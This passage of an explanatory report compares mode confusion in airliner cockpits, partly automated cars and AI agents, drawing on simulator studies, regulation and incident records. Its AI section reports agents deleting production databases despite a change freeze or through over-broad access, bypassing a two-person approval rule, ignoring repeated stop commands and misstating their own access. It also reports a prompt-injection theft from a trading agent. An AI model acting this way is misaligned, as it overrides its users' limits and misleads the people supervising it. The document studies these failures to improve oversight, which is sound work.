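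Another approach is to put the information where pilots already look. On a Boeing 777, a pilot may have to read and combine three labels to find out whether anything is holding the speed. *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance* (Li, Horn and colleagues, 2020) tested a display that puts a green border around the airspeed, altitude or heading when a mode controlling it is active. Twenty people with 40 to 11,000 flight hours watched a simulated landing at London Gatwick in which the modes changed unexpectedly. With the borders, they looked at the display more often but more briefly, and rated the task as less mentally demanding.

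Li and colleagues concluded that the borders improved situation awareness, but the participants were watching a recording, not flying. Shorter looks suggest that the display was easier to read, but they don't suggest that a pilot would draw the right conclusion from it and act in time.

The details of such a design would matter greatly in a case like Asiana 214, where one flight director was still giving speed guidance that the pilot flying was not following. A display that counted this guidance as control would have kept a reassuring green border around the falling airspeed, while one that counted only the autopilot and autothrottle would have removed the border.

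Pilots often like a new display before anyone has shown that it works. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics It Ought to Be in Pictures* (2000) reports that the first pilots to respond to a survey clearly preferred pictograms to text labels for modes. Some said the pictograms made automatic mode changes more obvious. But the survey used still pictures, and the pilots had nothing else to do while they looked at them.

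### Drawing the path ahead

A navigation display shows the route from above, so it reveals little about whether the aircraft will level off or miss an altitude restriction. A vertical situation display shows the flight from the side. Vakil's MIT master's thesis, *Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display* (1996), tested a version that drew the aircraft's predicted path as a green line and named its current and upcoming modes.

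Eight airline pilots each acted as the pilot monitoring while Vakil flew, and pressed a button to speak whenever something seemed wrong. They also had to keep a moving bar centered on the screen, to make the workload more realistic. Each pilot saw seven kinds of problem, once with the new display and once without it. A third of the flights had no problem at all.

| Problem | Average result with the new display | Statistical confidence |
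|---|---|---|
| Climb too steep, so low-speed protection takes over | Noticed 60.6 seconds sooner | 95% |
| Descent too steep, so high-speed protection takes over | Noticed 40.3 seconds sooner | 95% |
| Glideslope signal fails, and the autopilot switches to vertical speed | Noticed 17.2 seconds sooner | 80% |
| Tailwind forces a switch from VNAV path to VNAV speed | Noticed 4.7 seconds sooner | Not significant |
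| Flaps extended too early, so the aircraft starts to climb | Noticed 0.8 seconds later | Not significant |
| Aircraft does not level off at the selected altitude | Strayed 46 feet less | Not significant |
| Pilot flying selects the wrong altitude | Strayed 117 feet more | Not significant |

The new display helped most clearly in two cases where the aircraft was gradually approaching a speed limit. It showed where the aircraft would reach that limit and what would happen to its path afterward, so pilots didn't have to work this out in their heads. Some pilots could also report how far they would be from the required altitude. If the display had no effect, two or more of seven independent tests would reach 95% confidence only about 4% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

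The display helped less when pilots could get the information more directly. For example, they watched the ordinary altitude scale to see whether the aircraft leveled off. When Vakil selected the wrong altitude, some caught the mistake by watching him turn the knob.

The tailwind result is more worrying, because Albano and colleagues suggested that this mode change was a source of confusion for Brazilian pilots. The display showed the aircraft leaving its planned path, but pilots reacted only slightly faster, and none mentioned the wind. Vakil suspected that they lacked experience with vertical navigation. The display also showed what the aircraft would do but not why.

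Vakil measured understanding separately from detection. After each flight, the pilots explained what had caused the problem and what would have happened next, and he rated their answers on a three-level scale. Across all the problems, the pilots understood significantly more with the new display. The improvement was clearest for the climb that was too steep. But the sample was very small, and Vakil noted that volunteers might be unusually interested in new technology.

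Boeing began offering a vertical display as an option on the 737 in 2003. It later became an option on the 777, the 787 and the Airbus A350, according to Etherington, Kramer and colleagues in *Increasing Pilot's Understanding of Future Automation State*. But they point out that the display shows the planned path and the aircraft's current direction, which can be misleading when the speed is changing.

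Suppose the flight management system plans a descent at 290 knots, then a shallower stretch in which the aircraft slows to 250 knots before crossing a waypoint at 11,000 feet. If a controller asks the crew to slow to 250 knots early, the aircraft flies the shallow stretch first and ends up above the planned path. Its current direction would take it over the waypoint too high, but once it has slowed it will descend more steeply and cross at 11,000 feet without help. Pilots who can't see this extend the speed brakes, which are panels on the wings that add drag.

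Etherington and colleagues tested a NASA system that predicts the aircraft's path for the next five minutes and marks where the mode will change. Ten airline crews (20 pilots) flew it in a full-motion simulator. In the situation above, all the pilots used the speed brakes when they did not have the prediction. The prediction let them see that the brakes were unnecessary. On average, they rated the system just above 6 out of 7 for acceptability and in the "excellent" range on a standard usability scale.

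These ratings provide little evidence about mode confusion, and the researchers designed no failures or unusual events specifically to test the system. They also reported that many pilots forgot about the system and went back to using speed brakes when they became busy. This is a serious weakness in a display meant to help pilots when they are busy, though the researchers expected further training and daily use to reduce the problem.

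### Showing behavior instead of mode names

A more ambitious remedy is to replace the modes themselves. In 2004, when a typical airliner had about 25 modes, Daniel Boorman and Randall Mumaw of Boeing described a new interface for the autopilot and flight management system. Rosenkrans reports that the design had seven modes, which covered everything from taxiing to landing. Labels such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN" described what the aircraft was doing, so pilots would not have to memorize the rules behind labels like FLCH SPD.

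The designers wanted each automated way of flying to resemble what a pilot would do by hand, and rare tasks to be as simple as common ones. The interface would show whether the aircraft was following the stored flight plan or targets from the panel. It would also draw a preview line when a pilot entered a new target. The preview could help with one of the problems in the 2017 questionnaire by Mauro and colleagues, in which a pilot selected a lower altitude during altitude capture and the aircraft kept climbing.

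Some evidence suggests that clearer labels improve understanding. In 1998, Michael Feary and colleagues at NASA found that experienced pilots knew little about automation behaviors that had similar labels. The pilots predicted the automation's behavior significantly better when its feedback matched what it was doing.

Boeing patented some of its ideas for new interfaces, including those in *Apparatuses and methods for displaying autoflight information* (Boorman, Griffin and Gunn, 2013). But no airliner has replaced its modes with Boorman and Mumaw's seven. In *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, Mumaw (2021) wrote that a handful of redesigns had reduced or removed confusion and errors, but that the newest airliners had changed little. This favorable assessment of the redesigns is not independent, because Mumaw had worked on one of them.

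His "Plan B" was to keep the existing controls and labels and add an "interpreter" display, which airlines could install in aircraft they already owned. The display would use simple graphics to show what the automation was doing and what it would do next. These were two of the three questions Earl Wiener had used to sum up cockpit conversation.

NASA tested a similar idea in a simulator. *Evaluation of onboard system state and path awareness technologies during transport operations* (Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, 2020) compared displays like those of the Boeing 787 with a path display called "Automation Does What?" and another display that showed how the automation was configured. The researchers compared them using guided discussion and pilots' comments, and also collected flight and eye-tracking data. Comments can reveal whether pilots find a display clear, but an experiment like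 the one with false mode labels would better test whether they notice when something is wrong.

Schutte, Goodrich and Williams proposed a more radical change in *Synergistic Allocation of Flight Expertise on the Flight Deck (SAFEdeck)*. Pilots would command the aircraft only through the stick and throttle, not through the mode control panel or the flight management system. A pilot would steer onto a route, then pull a trigger to have the automation follow it. The pilot would have to take over again at important points, such as the start of a new section of the route.

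The stick and throttle would always move to match the commands reaching the control surfaces and engines, so pilots could feel what the automation was doing. The automation would rarely change mode by itself, except in cases such as an emergency landing after the pilot stopped responding. Regular manual flying would keep pilots in practice but would give up some of the convenience that made airlines want automation.

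### Calling out mode changes

A cheaper remedy is to have pilots say each mode change aloud. Rosenkrans reports that the Flight Safety Foundation's tool kit for preventing approach and landing accidents recommends this, and also recommends that pilots check that they have the right knob or button before using it. A callout makes one pilot read the label and gives the other a chance to disagree.

There is little evidence that callouts prevent mode confusion. Björklund and colleagues recorded callouts and eye movements in a simulator study and found that crews rarely followed the official procedures for monitoring and announcing modes, but this did not seem to affect the flight path or safety. The study did not include a comparison group of crews told to make every callout, so it cannot show whether callouts would have helped.

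Callouts may fall short when a mode changes without anyone deliberately selecting it, because nobody has a reason to announce the change. Two incident reports from 2007, which Rosenkrans quotes, suggest this problem. In one, the first officer of a DC-9 was cleaning the cockpit with a wet wipe and accidentally knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold. The aircraft climbed about 300 feet above its assigned altitude. In the other, a Boeing 737 flew through the wake of another aircraft during a turn, and the roll mode changed by itself. Neither pilot noticed until a controller intervened, by which time the aircraft was about 70 degrees off its heading.

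In the third case, a Boeing 757 crew selected a level change during an approach and descended below a minimum altitude. The aircraft was in the mode the first officer had selected, but that mode ignored the approach's altitude restrictions. The pilots could have announced the mode correctly and still made the same mistake.

The US airlines' trade association had made a broader recommendation in 1998, that pilots should deliberately scan the labels to find out which modes are active, and not only to confirm a selection they have just made. This could catch changes that nobody commanded, but pilots would have to keep checking labels that usually show nothing wrong.

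### Switching to simpler automation

Airlines also commonly teach pilots to switch to simpler automation, or fly by hand, when the aircraft does something they don't expect. A pilot who can't work out why the flight management system is turning the aircraft can select a heading directly and investigate later. This makes sense because the aircraft keeps moving while the crew works out what the automation is doing.

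The rule comes mainly from operational experience, and it can fail if pilots turn off only part of the automation. In both the Asiana 214 and Turkish 1951 accidents, pilots moved the thrust levers by hand but left the autothrottle on.

Manual control can also bring hidden problems, such as the badly tilted stabilizer at Nagoya or MCAS on the 737 MAX, which operated only when a pilot was flying by hand.

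Some airlines had organized their policies around "levels of automation," from manual flight up to full use of the flight management system. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group reported in 2013 that several had found this too simple, because pilots can combine the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle in many ways that cannot be ranked in a single order. A more useful rule would list which systems to disconnect and require pilots to check the thrust, speed and trim immediately afterward.

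Airlines can also forbid certain modes or require others. Pilots then have less to remember, but they get little practice with modes they may enter by accident.

### Training pilots to monitor

In *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (2020), NASA researchers Mumaw, Billman and Feary reviewed training in aviation, medicine, air traffic control, driving and sports for methods that might help pilots monitor the flight path. They argued that monitoring means making sense of a situation rather than scanning instruments in a fixed pattern, and concluded that training should help pilots understand what the aircraft is doing and what will happen next. They saw promise in teaching pilots to manage their tasks and communicate better, but considered some other aspects of monitoring poor candidates for training.

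The same group then tested a one-hour lesson based on this idea. It taught pilots to repeat a cycle of deciding what they most needed to know, looking for the evidence, and working out whether to act. In *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance* (Billman, Mumaw and colleagues, 2021), 19 first officers from a major US airline flew a Boeing 737 simulator before and after the lesson. The flights included problems such as an inappropriate mode or an aircraft drifting from its intended path, and the researchers scored how well the pilots identified and resolved them.

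Billman and colleagues found "modest but significant improvements." This is encouraging for such a short lesson, but every pilot received it. Without an untrained group for comparison, some of the gain may have come from practice in the simulator. They varied the order of the flights, which helps rule out that the later ones were easier, but does not remove the effect of practice.

The pilots were also volunteers, most of them in their first five years at the airline. The researchers had recruited newer pilots, expecting them to benefit most, so more experienced pilots might gain less. The trial could not show whether the improvement would last for months or prevent confusion during ordinary flights.

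Even very good training cannot make up for information that the cockpit never shows, such as the hidden altitude in the autopilot that Degani and Heymann analyzed.

### What regulators ask for

The FAA's rule on flight guidance systems, 25.1329, mainly concerns the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director. The FAA amended the rule in 2006, for the first time since 1964, and also adopted advice based on earlier mistakes. For example, pilots had confused the speed and heading knobs because they felt alike, and had changed modes by accident because some switches moved too easily. Rosenkrans reports that manufacturers must now consider such errors during design.

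A separate rule, 25.1302, covers cockpit equipment more generally. Since 2013, it has required that equipment behave in ways that are "predictable and unambiguous" where this matters to the crew, and that pilots be able to intervene in a way that suits the task. It also requires manufacturers to help crews manage their errors as far as practicable. This is close to what researchers on mode confusion had asked for, but the rule sets no limit on the share of pilots who may misunderstand a mode, so the manufacturer and the FAA still have to judge whether a design is clear enough.

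The FAA's 2022 Advisory Circular 120-123, written for airlines, treats manual flying, automation and monitoring as parts of the single job of managing the aircraft's path and energy. This is a sensible response to accidents such as Asiana 214, in which the crew had to manage all three at once. But the circular is advisory and can't change what the cockpit shows.

IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, goes further in a position paper on automated systems that affect an aircraft's path, speed or energy. It says pilots must be continuously aware of these systems, be able to override or disengage them instantly, and have final authority over the aircraft. The autopilot that the Nagoya crew fought would have failed this standard. Awareness is harder to guarantee than the ability to override or disengage a system. IFALPA calls for clear indications, intuitive controls and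 strong training, but all the parties in the Asiana dispute would probably have agreed to those in principle.

### Why so little has changed

*Information Management on the Flight Deck of Highly Automated Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) compared the older Boeing 737-500 and Airbus A320 airliners with the newer Boeing 787 and Airbus A350. The newer cockpits have larger screens and much more information, including vertical displays. But all four aircraft still show mode labels across the top of the main flight display, and their mode selection panels are much alike.

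Some of the changes may even make it harder to follow the automation. The approach button on the 737-500 is only for instrument landing system approaches, while on the 787 it works for many kinds of approach. The 737-500 also has a trim wheel that turns as the stabilizer moves. The 787 has no wheel and makes no sound when the trim changes, though it shows the exact trim position on a screen. The A350 has a new mode that, if the autopilot is on, steers the aircraft away from a possible collision and then returns to the earlier settings. Sarter notes that there is little data on how changes in the amount and type of information affect pilots' performance.

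Mumaw blames economics for the lack of redesign and gives three main reasons. One is the type rating, which qualifies a pilot to fly a particular type of aircraft. If two models are similar enough to share a rating, an airline can use the same pilots on both with little extra training. A new autopilot interface could put the shared rating at risk.

The second reason is certification. A manufacturer would have to convince regulators, who already know the old interface, that a new one is safe, and a delay could be very expensive. Manufacturers that modify an existing aircraft can also often certify the parts they do not significantly change under older rules. The third reason is the cost of training thousands of pilots to use a different interface.

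The 737 MAX shows how strong these incentives can be. A US House committee found that Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training to move to the MAX from the previous 737. The agreement gave Boeing a direct reason to avoid changes that pilots would have to learn. This makes Mumaw's explanation more plausible, though it does not prove that the same concern stopped Boeing from adopting the seven-mode interface.

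Safety organizations have long known about the problem. In 2003, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between the US government and industry, called for guidelines to eliminate mode confusion in new aircraft and for a study of whether they could apply to existing ones. Sixteen years later, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (2019) was still asking NASA to work with the FAA and manufacturers on displays that would intuitively show the automation's current and future state.

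Safety is another argument for changing cockpits slowly. Pilots build habits around the interface they know, and a new design can turn those habits into errors. The Asiana pilot expected his 777 to add thrust as an A320 would. SAFEdeck would create a similar risk. A pilot used to today's panels might turn the heading knob and expect the aircraft to follow, but turning a knob on SAFEdeck's target panel would set a target without changing the aircraft's path. The risk would be greatest during the transition, when pilots might move between old and new cockpits and fall back on old habits under pressure.

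This is a good reason to test new designs on experienced pilots in busy, unusual situations, but not to keep the old interface forever. Pilots trained on the current design already make errors with it, and new pilots have to learn its exceptions. As the MAX showed, an aircraft can also behave in unfamiliar ways even when its interface is familiar.

An added display like Mumaw's interpreter would avoid much of the transition risk because the controls and labels would stay the same. But it would leave the complicated modes in place and give pilots another display to monitor. It would also have to predict the automation's behavior correctly, since a wrong prediction could mislead a crew that had come to rely on the display.

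Fuel savings may persuade airlines to change where safety alone has not. Etherington and colleagues calculated that letting the automation meet the altitude restriction without speed brakes saved 500 pounds of fuel, or about 75 gallons, during a descent of only 8,000 feet. They had not designed the study to measure fuel use, and the figure comes from one short part of one arrival. They suggested checking it with simulations of real arrivals and controllers' instructions, which would not require pilots.

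## What changes when the supervised system is a car or an AI agent?

Drivers of partly automated cars lose track of modes much as pilots do, but they have little or no training and sometimes only a few seconds to recover. AI agents, which take a series of actions toward a user's goal, also have modes. For example, a setting may control whether an agent can change files without asking. But an agent's behavior also depends on its training and on all the text in the conversation, so a user who knows every setting may still not know what the agent will do next.

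### Drivers have no type training

A driver can rent an unfamiliar car and turn on its automation within minutes, whereas a pilot needs a type rating before flying passengers in an unfamiliar aircraft.

Some drivers don't know which automated features their car has. *Do I have it?* surveyed 1,487 US owners of cars that came with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance as standard. Of these owners, 17.1% wrongly believed that their car lacked adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% that it lacked lane keeping assistance. They were not necessarily confused about a mode, and some may not have recognized the features' names. But a driver who doesn't know that a car has lane keeping assistance has no reason to check whether it is on.

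Engineers sort driving automation into numbered levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly and is fully responsible for driving. At Level 3, the driver can do something else until the car signals them to take over. In a car that offers both levels, a switch between them also changes whether the driver has to supervise.

In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) studied such a car on a highway in Gothenburg, Sweden. Sixteen people each drove a modified Volvo for about 45 minutes. They could drive manually or use Level 2, and Level 3 was available on certain stretches. During Level 3, an experimenter hidden in the back seat drove the car. All the participants regularly drove cars with adaptive cruise control, and the researchers gave them an introduction like the one a dealer gives a new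 owner.

| What happened | Drivers (of 16) | Times |
|---|---|---|
| Switched Level 2 off without meaning to | 3 | 6 |
| Took their hands off the wheel in Level 2, which required hands on | 5 | 11 |
| Kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3, which did not | 3 | 12 |
| Were unsure of the mode after Level 3 ended | 3 | 3 |

The drivers who switched Level 2 off by accident had pressed the brake or the accelerator. They noticed after some time that it was off, but didn't understand why. One said, "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to."

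When Level 3 ended, the car always returned to manual driving. Two of the three drivers who were unsure of the mode had expected it to return to Level 2, which they had used before. A driver who acted on that belief would rely on the car to steer when it was no longer steering. But Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which drivers preferred a return to manual, so no single rule would suit every driver.

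It is harder to tell why some drivers took their hands off the wheel in Level 2. They may have thought they were in Level 3, misunderstood the instructions, or been testing the car. In two of the 11 cases, their hands hovered beside the wheel. Because the study had 16 drivers, it is better evidence of what kinds of error occur than of how common they are. Practice might also help, since all the confusion after Level 3 occurred the first time the car handed back control.

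Kim and colleagues describe a 2020 road study by Wilson and colleagues in which drivers often discovered a mode change from the car's speed rather than its display. The drivers missed an accidental deactivation even when a sound accompanied it. Novakazi (2025) cites cases of the opposite mistake, in which drivers believed the automation was off when it was on.

What a driver learns in one car may be wrong in the next. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compares four systems. If the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on, but General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stop centering the car. The Asiana pilot similarly carried over an expectation from the A320, even though he had taken a training course.

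### Steering that turns off the steering

Tesla's Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with a cruise control that follows traffic. In the cars that the US road safety regulator investigated, turning the wheel firmly enough canceled Autosteer but left the cruise control on. The car then still controlled its speed, but the driver had to steer.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes between 2018 and August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially thought to have been in use. The regulator attributed 111 of them to this kind of override. That is almost a fifth of the 579 left after excluding crashes that were another driver's fault, did not involve Autopilot or could not be classified.

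Investigators examined 55 of the 111 crashes in detail. In 43 of the 55, the car crashed less than five seconds after the override, whereas the Asiana crew had more than a minute after HOLD appeared. The 55 crashes had much milder consequences than the Asiana crash, with one injury and no deaths.

In both cases, a person intervened by hand and thereby switched off one automatic function while another stayed on. But what the drivers believed is less clear. Based on videos and vehicle data, NHTSA wrote that they "may have inadvertently or unknowingly" deactivated Autosteer. They may have falsely believed that Autosteer was still on, but a driver who knocked the wheel while looking at a phone may have had no belief about the mode at all.

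The regulator blamed the crashes on both inattentive drivers and Autopilot's design. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off, and the regulator thought this could discourage drivers from staying involved in the driving. The other manufacturers' systems it tested paused lane centering while the driver steered, then resumed it automatically. In December 2023, after these crashes, Tesla issued a recall to address Autopilot's weak controls on driver attention.

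Clearer modes would not prevent every crash in an automated car. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examined two crashes in which Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles, killing three people in total. After the first, in San Antonio, the driver correctly told police that BlueCruise was on. The NTSB found that the car's central screen had distracted him and that he relied too heavily on the automation. The car had alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before the crash.

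It is too early to say whether mode confusion played a part in a more recent crash. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver told police the self-driving software was on. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), he had engaged the software but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause or reported what the driver expected the car to do.

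### Do AI agents have modes?

Users can often choose how much an agent may do without their approval. In 2025, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, listed four permission modes. In plan mode, the agent could read files but not change them or run commands. In the default mode, it asked permission the first time it used each tool. A mode for accepting edits let it change files without asking, and a bypass mode skipped all permission prompts.

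An AI agent's planning and execution settings fit the definition of a mode well, because the same input has different effects in each. The instruction "Remove the old customer records" might produce a plan in one mode and delete the records in another. A user who has forgotten which mode is active can make the same kind of error as a typist who has forgotten that Caps Lock is on.

A user may also not realize that an agent can act at all. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs in his neighborhood. The agent bought a dozen for about $31. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that could only report would have answered with a list.

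Other mode changes come from the product. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a "router" to choose between a fast model and one that reasoned for longer, based on factors such as the difficulty of the request and the tools it needed. Users who reached their usage limit got a smaller model. These are indirect mode changes, and a user who judged the system by its answers to hard questions could be wrong about how carefully it would handle the next question.

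An agent's behavior can also shift without any change of setting or model. Wang and colleagues describe a Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Its assigned goal was always to make a profit, but customers repeatedly talked it into cutting prices and giving away goods, and it also bought a live fish. Eventually it set its prices to zero, and the business went broke.

The customers' messages had gradually changed what this agent was likely to do. Nobody had designed a "generous mode," written rules for it or decided when it should begin. The agent's owner could have held a false belief about how it would behave, but calling this mode confusion would stretch the term, as it would for the 737 MAX.

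| Kind of change | What causes it | Are there written rules? | Could a label show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission setting | The user's choice | Yes, if ordinary software enforces the setting | Yes |
| Automatic switch of model | The product | Partly, because a router can itself be a trained model | Yes, by naming the model |
| Shift in learned behavior | Training, instructions and earlier text | No | Only if someone can detect and name the shift |

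### Counting the configurations

Even the states that a label could show add up quickly. As an illustration, suppose an agent has 4 permission settings, 3 models and 10 tools, such as a web browser and an email account, each of which can be on or off. The number of configurations is

4 × 3 × 2¹⁰ = 12,288

That is 48 times the 256 combinations of mode labels on the Boeing 747-400.

Many of these differences would not matter to the user, so a display could leave them out under Degani and colleagues' test. Suppose one permission setting blocks all changes, and six of the ten tools do nothing except make changes. Turning those six on or off has no effect under that setting, so its 3,072 configurations reduce to 48 (3 × 2⁴). The total falls only to 9,264, because the other three settings still allow changes.

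The count also leaves out the agent's memory, its standing instructions and the powers of any account it uses. An account's powers can matter more than the permission setting. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that found an access token (a kind of password for software) issued for managing internet domains. The token also allowed the agent to delete data, and the agent used it to delete a company's production database and backups in about nine seconds.

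In another case, an Amazon agent called Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when assigned to fix a bug. This let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A list of the agent's own settings would not have revealed either problem.

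### What 695 incidents can and cannot show

Wang and colleagues collected these cases from two public databases of AI incidents. They kept 695 in which a deployed agent had caused harm through its interaction with people, and sorted them into 12 types of failure, allowing an incident to belong to several types. They also coded each incident as low autonomy if the person was involved in each step, or high autonomy if the agent worked by itself between points of human involvement.

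Their definition of an agent is broad. The collection includes chatbots, Amazon's Alexa and a fatal Tesla crash from 2016, and about two-thirds of the incidents are low autonomy. None of the 12 types is mode confusion, but several resemble problems from aircraft and ships:

| Type of failure | Incidents | Low / high autonomy | A similar earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited visibility | 38 | 19 / 19 | Nagoya, where the crew could not easily see the stabilizer move |
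| Insufficient control | 81 | 45 / 36 | Nagoya, where a firm push did not disconnect the autopilot |
| Failure goes undetected | 152 | 114 / 38 | The *Royal Majesty*, off course for a day and a half |
| No timely intervention | 60 | 6 / 54 | Asiana 214's stall warning, under four seconds before impact |
| Behavior drifts over time | 56 | 43 / 13 | None, since an autopilot's rules do not change with use |

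Limited visibility means that users can't tell what an agent is doing, has done or plans to do. A user who asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop could not see which files it was removing, and a folder with about 15 years of family photos disappeared. In another case, an attacker planted instructions in the queue of an agent that traded cryptocurrency. The instructions were waiting to take effect, much like an armed mode with no label, and nobody saw them until about $106,200 had left the account.

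An undetected failure is an error that nobody notices before it affects later actions or other people. The website-building agent Lovable wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went online with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. As with many automation surprises, people discovered the error only through its consequences. But it was an ordinary programming mistake, and knowing the agent's mode would not have revealed it.

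The best-known case in the collection is closer to mode confusion. In July 2025, a company founder was using a Replit coding agent during an explicit freeze on changes. The agent deleted the company's production database anyway, and the founder found out afterward. Wang and colleagues classify this as insufficient control, because the agent did not follow a limit set in advance.

Wang and colleagues explain that a prohibition typed into a prompt is only a request, which the agent weighs against others. Plan mode in Claude Code and an instruction to "only make a plan" may look equally firm to a user, but software can block an action in plan mode, while the instruction works only if the model follows it. A user could reasonably think of a freeze typed into a prompt as a mode in which the agent can't change anything, but that would be a false belief about how the system behaves, even if the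 user remembered the instruction perfectly.

The counts do not measure how often any of these failures happen. The databases contain incidents that became public, so they probably overrepresent severe harm, consumer products and events covered by English-language news. Failures that companies caught internally, or that nobody noticed, rarely appear. Most of the high-autonomy cases are recent, so comparing low and high autonomy also partly compares older and newer systems.

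The collection is incomplete even for those databases. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged, which suggests they missed roughly 230 in all. The 23 fitted the existing types, so the list of types is probably more reliable than the numbers.

Both databases also omit much of what an accident investigator would want to know, including how much autonomy the agent had, whether it had to stop for approval, and how many actions it took after the last human input. The records therefore cannot show how many of the 695 incidents began with a false belief about a mode. On Asiana 214, by contrast, investigators could date the change to HOLD to the second and question the crew about it.

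### The same setting, but different behavior

An autopilot mode has written rules. They may be complicated or badly explained, as they were for the 777's autothrottle, but an engineer can look them up and a model checker can search them for behavior that could surprise a pilot. The same methods could check an AI agent's permission settings where ordinary software enforces them, but they could not list everything a language model might do within those settings.

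An agent may also act differently when a user repeats a request, even if the displayed settings haven't changed. Developers often build some randomness into how a model chooses its words, and small differences in the request's wording or in earlier messages can also change the result. Users rarely phrase a request exactly the same way twice, so they may see different behavior even without the randomness.

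Inconsistent behavior is harder to learn from experience. A pilot can learn from one trial what an autopilot will do in a given situation, provided it follows fixed rules and the pilot can see everything they depend on. An agent that has behaved well in ten independent tries could still have a failure rate as high as about 26% (at 95% confidence, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The user may take those successes as a reason to stop checking.

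Like an AI agent, the autopilot with the hidden height could do different things in what looked like the same state. But engineers could identify that height and show it, or change the rule. Users have no comparable single number to check for whether an agent is about to ignore a freeze.

A good mental model of an agent must therefore include a range of possible actions. Bredereke and Lankenau's definition of mode confusion allows for such vague expectations, so a user who knows that an agent might disregard an instruction is not confused when it does. But the database is still at risk unless the user also limits what the agent can access.

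### Where agents are easier to supervise

Unlike an aircraft in flight, a coding agent can often stop and wait for hours with little harm while the user works out what it is doing. The user can also read its plan before it acts. These differences remove much of the time pressure that made mode confusion dangerous at Nagoya and San Francisco.

The advantage disappears if the agent does not pause before an important step. The coding agent that deleted a database in nine seconds left people less time to react than pilots had in most of the cockpit cases. Wang and colleagues warn that even when an agent does ask for approval, people may come to approve requests without really checking them, much as pilots can stop checking automation that usually works.

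Stopping an agent can also be harder than disconnecting an autopilot. An alignment director at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw begin deleting her email and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It kept going until she reached her computer and shut down the program. By then she had permanently lost more than 200 emails.

Much of an agent's work can be undone, unlike a plane crash. If an agent edits a copy of a document, for example, the user can discard the copy, provided the agent has left the original intact. But Google's Antigravity agent, while clearing temporary files for one project, ran a command that erased a whole section of the user's drive. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. In another case, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed a stranger from the waiting list and could not restore the person's place.

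Agents can also keep a detailed log of every command and result that users can read at their own pace. A log is most useful for finding out what went wrong, but it may come too late to prevent it. At one financial company, an agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone disguised the request as routine administration, and the system logged the export only after the data had left.

Finally, a user can ask an agent Wiener's three questions directly: what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. No autopilot can answer them in words. This could greatly help a user who would not know which of 12,288 configurations to look up, but the answers can be wrong. Snapchat's My AI told a user that it did not have access to their location, then named the nearest McDonald's. The same model produces both an agent's actions and its explanation of them, so a user who needs to rely on the explanation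 should compare it with a log that the surrounding software recorded independently.

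## What must a person be able to see to supervise a system with very many modes?

A person supervising an AI agent needs to see only a small part of its state. A display can leave out any difference in state that would not change what the person should do. It should therefore show the agent's current goal, what the agent may do without asking, actions that are waiting or permanent, changes nobody commanded, and when the agent will stop. Researchers have tested one of these with AI agents, using a list of what a command does to the user's files. The list worked well, but its readers were AI models. The other four are mostly inferred from aviation.

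### Why a complete list would fail

The imaginary agent with 12,288 configurations would need only 12 labels, which would fit on a single line: one for its permission setting, one for its model and ten for its tools. But the user would have to look at the right moment, notice which label had changed and know whether it mattered. Airline pilots often fail to do this with three labels, even though they have far more training.

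A complete record of the agent's actions would be worse. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced everything that agents' shell commands did. Shell commands are lines of text that make a computer run a program. The median trace was 62.5 kilobytes, or about 10,000 words, while the median summary of the events that mattered was 0.9 kilobytes.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Only 20% said they logged or audited the agents' actions, and 69% agreed that reading agents' code line by line could not keep up with the amount produced.

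Degani and colleagues' adequacy test can help decide what to cut, because it lets a display merge any states that the user's task never requires telling apart. An agent's supervisor can only leave it alone, answer its request, correct it, stop it, or undo what it did. The display should show a difference between states if it would change which of these the supervisor chooses. For example, it should show that the agent is about to delete the only copy of a file, but it can usually omit the order in which the agent reads files.

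Because designers can overlook a task, a full log is still worth keeping for investigations, even if nobody watches it.

### Five things to show

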